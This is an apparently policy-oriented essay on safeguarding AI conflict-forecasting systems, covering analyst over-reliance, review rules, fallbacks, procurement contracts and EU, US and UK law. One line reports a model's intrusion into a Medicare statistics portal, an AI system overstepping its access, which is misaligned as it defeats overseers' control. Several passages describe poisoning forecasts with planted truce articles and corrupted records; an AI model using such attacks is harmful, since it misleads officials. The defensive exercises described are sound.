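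The evidence for this method is good but mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews studies in which deciding first, or waiting for the AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. But three methods of this type failed in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, a task closer to forecasting unrest than most of the others. Forecasting first would also take 50 hours a month for 200 districts at 15 minutes each, so a ministry might do it only for districts near the threshold in either of the last two months.

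Analysts also need to see the sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. A planted article would still appear in such a list, so the system should also show the original page, the publisher the software has verified, and how many of the reports trace back to the same reporter. Explanations have reduced over-reliance only when checking them was easier than doing the task unaided, so a contact's telephone number beside the forecast may help more than a page of the model's reasoning.

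The reviewer also needs the authority both to cancel the system's alerts and to issue a warning when the system gives none. If standing orders require a written justification for cancelling an alert but not for accepting a forecast of no danger, reviewers will overlook threats the system misses. The ministry should score reviewers' revised forecasts alongside the system's originals to learn whose changes improve accuracy.

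Training can give analysts feedback they do not get from wars. A ministry could have new analysts judge a hundred old forecasts and tell them after each one what happened. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the American research centre CSET, recommends that organisations set qualification standards for users. Three experiments in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* suggest that warnings about an AI system should state how often it is wrong instead of how often it is right.

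### When to stop trusting a forecast

Review usually starts with an alert, so a ministry also needs a way to check forecasts that stay below the threshold. Checking every forecast that drops from above the threshold to below it is far more useful than checking quiet districts at random. If one of 177 quiet districts will turn violent, a random sample of ten has a 6% chance of including it.

Suppose the border province's forecast falls from 0.15 to 0.05 after reports of a truce, and that one in ten such falls is caused by a planted article. When the article is planted, the right forecast is still 0.15, and responding would save 3 million on average at a cost of 2 million, a gain of 1 million. A telephone call that always exposed the false report would therefore be worth 100,000 on average each time a forecast fell. Even if only one fall in a thousand were false, the call would be worth 1,000,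 which is probably more than it costs.

A written rule spares analysts from having to argue the case in the middle of a crisis. It might look like this:

| What the analysts notice | What they do |
|---|---|
| One report takes a forecast below the threshold | Keep the alert open until someone has called the province |
| A source that supplied many records has closed | Mark the forecast "not enough data" and ask the embassy |
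| After an update, the model answers a fixed set of old questions differently | Return to the previous version until the supplier explains |
| Data fail a signature check, or settings differ from the approved copy | Stop using the system and switch to the fallback |

The rule should also name the person who can declare the system fit for use again, because an official who wants a forecast before a meeting will be tempted to restore the system too soon.

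A good fallback can be simple, and it lets a ministry switch off a system it doubts. Past violence is the strongest predictor in current conflict models, so last week's forecasts, printed and locked away, remain a fair guide during a short outage. The ministry would also need a paper list of embassies and aid workers to call, with somebody responsible for each district.

A fallback works only if people practise it. When the CodeRED warning service failed, officials in Fort Worth could still send alerts by a second route. Analysts who always start from the model's forecast will gradually lose the ability to make their own, which is another reason to have them forecast before they see it.

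### Exercises with corrupted inputs

Hershkovitz advises agencies to run war games in which AI outputs are plausible but unreliable. Hughes and colleagues ran a related exercise with 16 senior British officials, using invented results from a fictitious AI system in a scenario about election security. The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They trusted the AI more to identify events than to explain causes, and would have used it to start an investigation but would not have based a high-stakes decision on it alone. They knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The exercise excluded attacks on the AI system.

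An exercise for early warning would add those attacks. The organisers would copy the system onto a separate network, plant false truce reports in some districts, remove real reports from others and alter a few records, then count how many of the corrupted forecasts each analyst caught. Each analyst would need to be tested on many corrupted forecasts, because if an analyst catches 4 of 12, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 61%.

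People look harder when they know that something is wrong, so even a large exercise will overstate how well they do in ordinary work. Airport security services get round this by projecting images of guns and knives onto real X-ray scans and telling screeners straight away whether they caught them. To train analysts to prevent false alarms, a ministry could slip false forecasts into their ordinary work in the same way, as long as the software revealed them before the analysts passed anything on. Otherwise the training itself might cause a false alarm.

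### Access, isolated networks and contracts

In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to correct it. The agency then required two people to send an alert. A ministry should likewise require two people to change its alert threshold, and have someone outside the team compare the settings with an approved copy every month. In the earlier example of a raised threshold, a monthly check would limit the loss to about 20 million, instead of 240 million over a year.

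Keeping sensitive models on air-gapped computers, which have no outside connection, makes theft much harder, but it doesn't keep out false information, because a planted article arrives in the daily news file with the real ones. Malicious software can also get in. Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached them on USB sticks.

A ministry that buys forecasts has to put many of its protections in the contract. The supplier should name its base model, give notice before changing it, keep the old version available for several months, and let the ministry run its test questions on every update. It should store the ministry's queries only as long as necessary and never train on them. It should also keep recent backups, which CodeRED's supplier lacked, and prove that it can restore them.

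The ministry also needs to be able to change suppliers. A right to export its data and past forecasts in a usable format makes this possible. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn against committing to the first company on the market, since nobody yet knows where the best methods will come from and a sole supplier can raise its prices. A second supplier with a different base model also lets the ministry compare forecasts.

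### Reporting incidents

OpenAI recorded its model's intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal 29 days before it told the Australian government. A contract can require notice within 24 hours, and can also cover the supplier's own suppliers, where such an attack may begin.

Incident reports within the ministry should cover near misses as well as damage, because a planted article that one analyst finds may also have reached an ally whose system searches the same news. The ministry should also keep a dated copy of every page its system retrieves, and protect the copies as carefully as it protects the analysts' questions.

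The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive already requires central government bodies to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to give more detail within 72 hours, though it exempts bodies that work on national security and defence. The directive covers incidents in networks and computer systems. A false truce report involves no break-in, so a ministry that finds one may have no duty to tell anybody.

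### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their working lives. They must withstand faults, for example through backup plans, and resist outsiders who try to change their results. The article names data poisoning, tampering with ready-made models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 14 requires that human supervisors be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and overrule or stop it.

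These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS says the dates moved because technical standards and guidance were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

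Even then, the duties will not apply to most early-warning systems, because the law's list of high-risk uses does not include forecasting wars, epidemics or storms.

| System | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Conflict forecasts used only for national security | Exempt from the whole Act |
| Conflict forecasts used to plan aid | Covered by the Act, but not high-risk |
| Forecasts of displacement by region | Not high-risk; Parliament proposed listing forecasts of migration trends, but the final law left them out |
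| Software that assesses the risk posed by an individual migrant | High-risk |
| Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Safety controls for water or electricity supply | High-risk |

Borderline cases may depend on the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes. The exemption covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. A foreign ministry that also used its system to plan food aid would lose the exemption for that use, but the high-risk duties still wouldn't apply.

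Language-model forecasters get some indirect protection from the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. These duties do not cover the search and filtering software that a forecasting company builds around the model, which is where planted articles enter.

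### American and British rules

American national-security agencies have had written principles for AI since about 2020. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, saw a gap between such principles and concrete action. A more specific White House framework of October 2024 barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI unless they warned the reader, a rule that fits the mistaken report about the Chinese ship. In January 2025 a new administration ordered a review of its predecessor's AI policies.

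The White House budget office issued two memoranda for civilian agencies in April 2025. One requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, train its operators and keep humans in charge. AI is high-impact if it is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This could include a forecast used to decide where relief goes. The other memorandum directs agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier. Both leave out national-security systems, so they would apply more readily to a hunger forecast than to an intelligence agency's forecast of a coup.

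Britain relies mostly on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 asks departments to keep meaningful human control of AI. A separate standard requires central departments to publish records of algorithms that affect the public, with exceptions for national security. A voluntary code from January 2025 covers the security of AI systems, including protection against data poisoning.

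British intelligence assessments must also meet common analytical standards, introduced after an inquiry into the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Among other things, assessments must be auditable, rigorous and open about uncertainty. Hughes and colleagues recommended adding a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, with checks on robustness and security. They also recommended brief training for ministers and their staff, and guidance on when a report should mention that AI contributed to it.

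The American and British rules govern how officials build, buy and use AI. None of them sets a minimum test score for resisting planted news, or requires a ministry to investigate when its system fails to forecast a war.

### Cost and delay

The strongest objection to all these measures is that checks could make a warning arrive too late. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that checking AI results by hand could cancel out the time AI saves. How much this matters depends on the event. An earthquake alert may give people only seconds, so no one can review it, and engineers must build the safeguards into the software beforehand. A flash flood leaves perhaps an hour or two, which is enough for a second person to confirm the warning. Conflict forecasts are made weeks or months ahead, and confirming one in an hour-long telephone call takes up about 0.3% of a two-week warning.

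Money is a more serious difficulty. Balakrishnan and colleagues made rough estimates by comparison with American military organisations.

| Phase | Staff | Start-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| Separate models | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| Single platform | 400–600 | $520 million–$1.06 billion | $80–120 million |

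Over ten years, the separate models would cost roughly $2.6–5.2 billion, about twice the platform's $1.3–2.3 billion. A large intelligence service might pay the difference to contain any breach. The platform could also cost more than estimated, because it depends on technical advances that have not yet happened.

No aid agency could pay for either. Even reading the advice is a burden. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) count 7,741 recommendations in 52 guidance documents, which earlier work at their research centre had condensed to 258. A data officer who spent half a day on each of the 258 would need 129 working days.

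Small organisations could leave most of this work to others. If a large ministry tested a commercial forecaster against planted articles and published the results, every aid agency that used the product would benefit, though attackers could read the results too. The cheapest measures need no specialist: a printed fallback list, a second person to approve changes to the threshold, and a call to field staff whenever a forecast suddenly improves.

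Safeguards can also drive people away from the safer tool. Many aid workers already use commercial AI tools on their own initiative. If the approved system requires three forms and a two-day wait, some will paste their question, and perhaps a list of displaced people, into a public chatbot.
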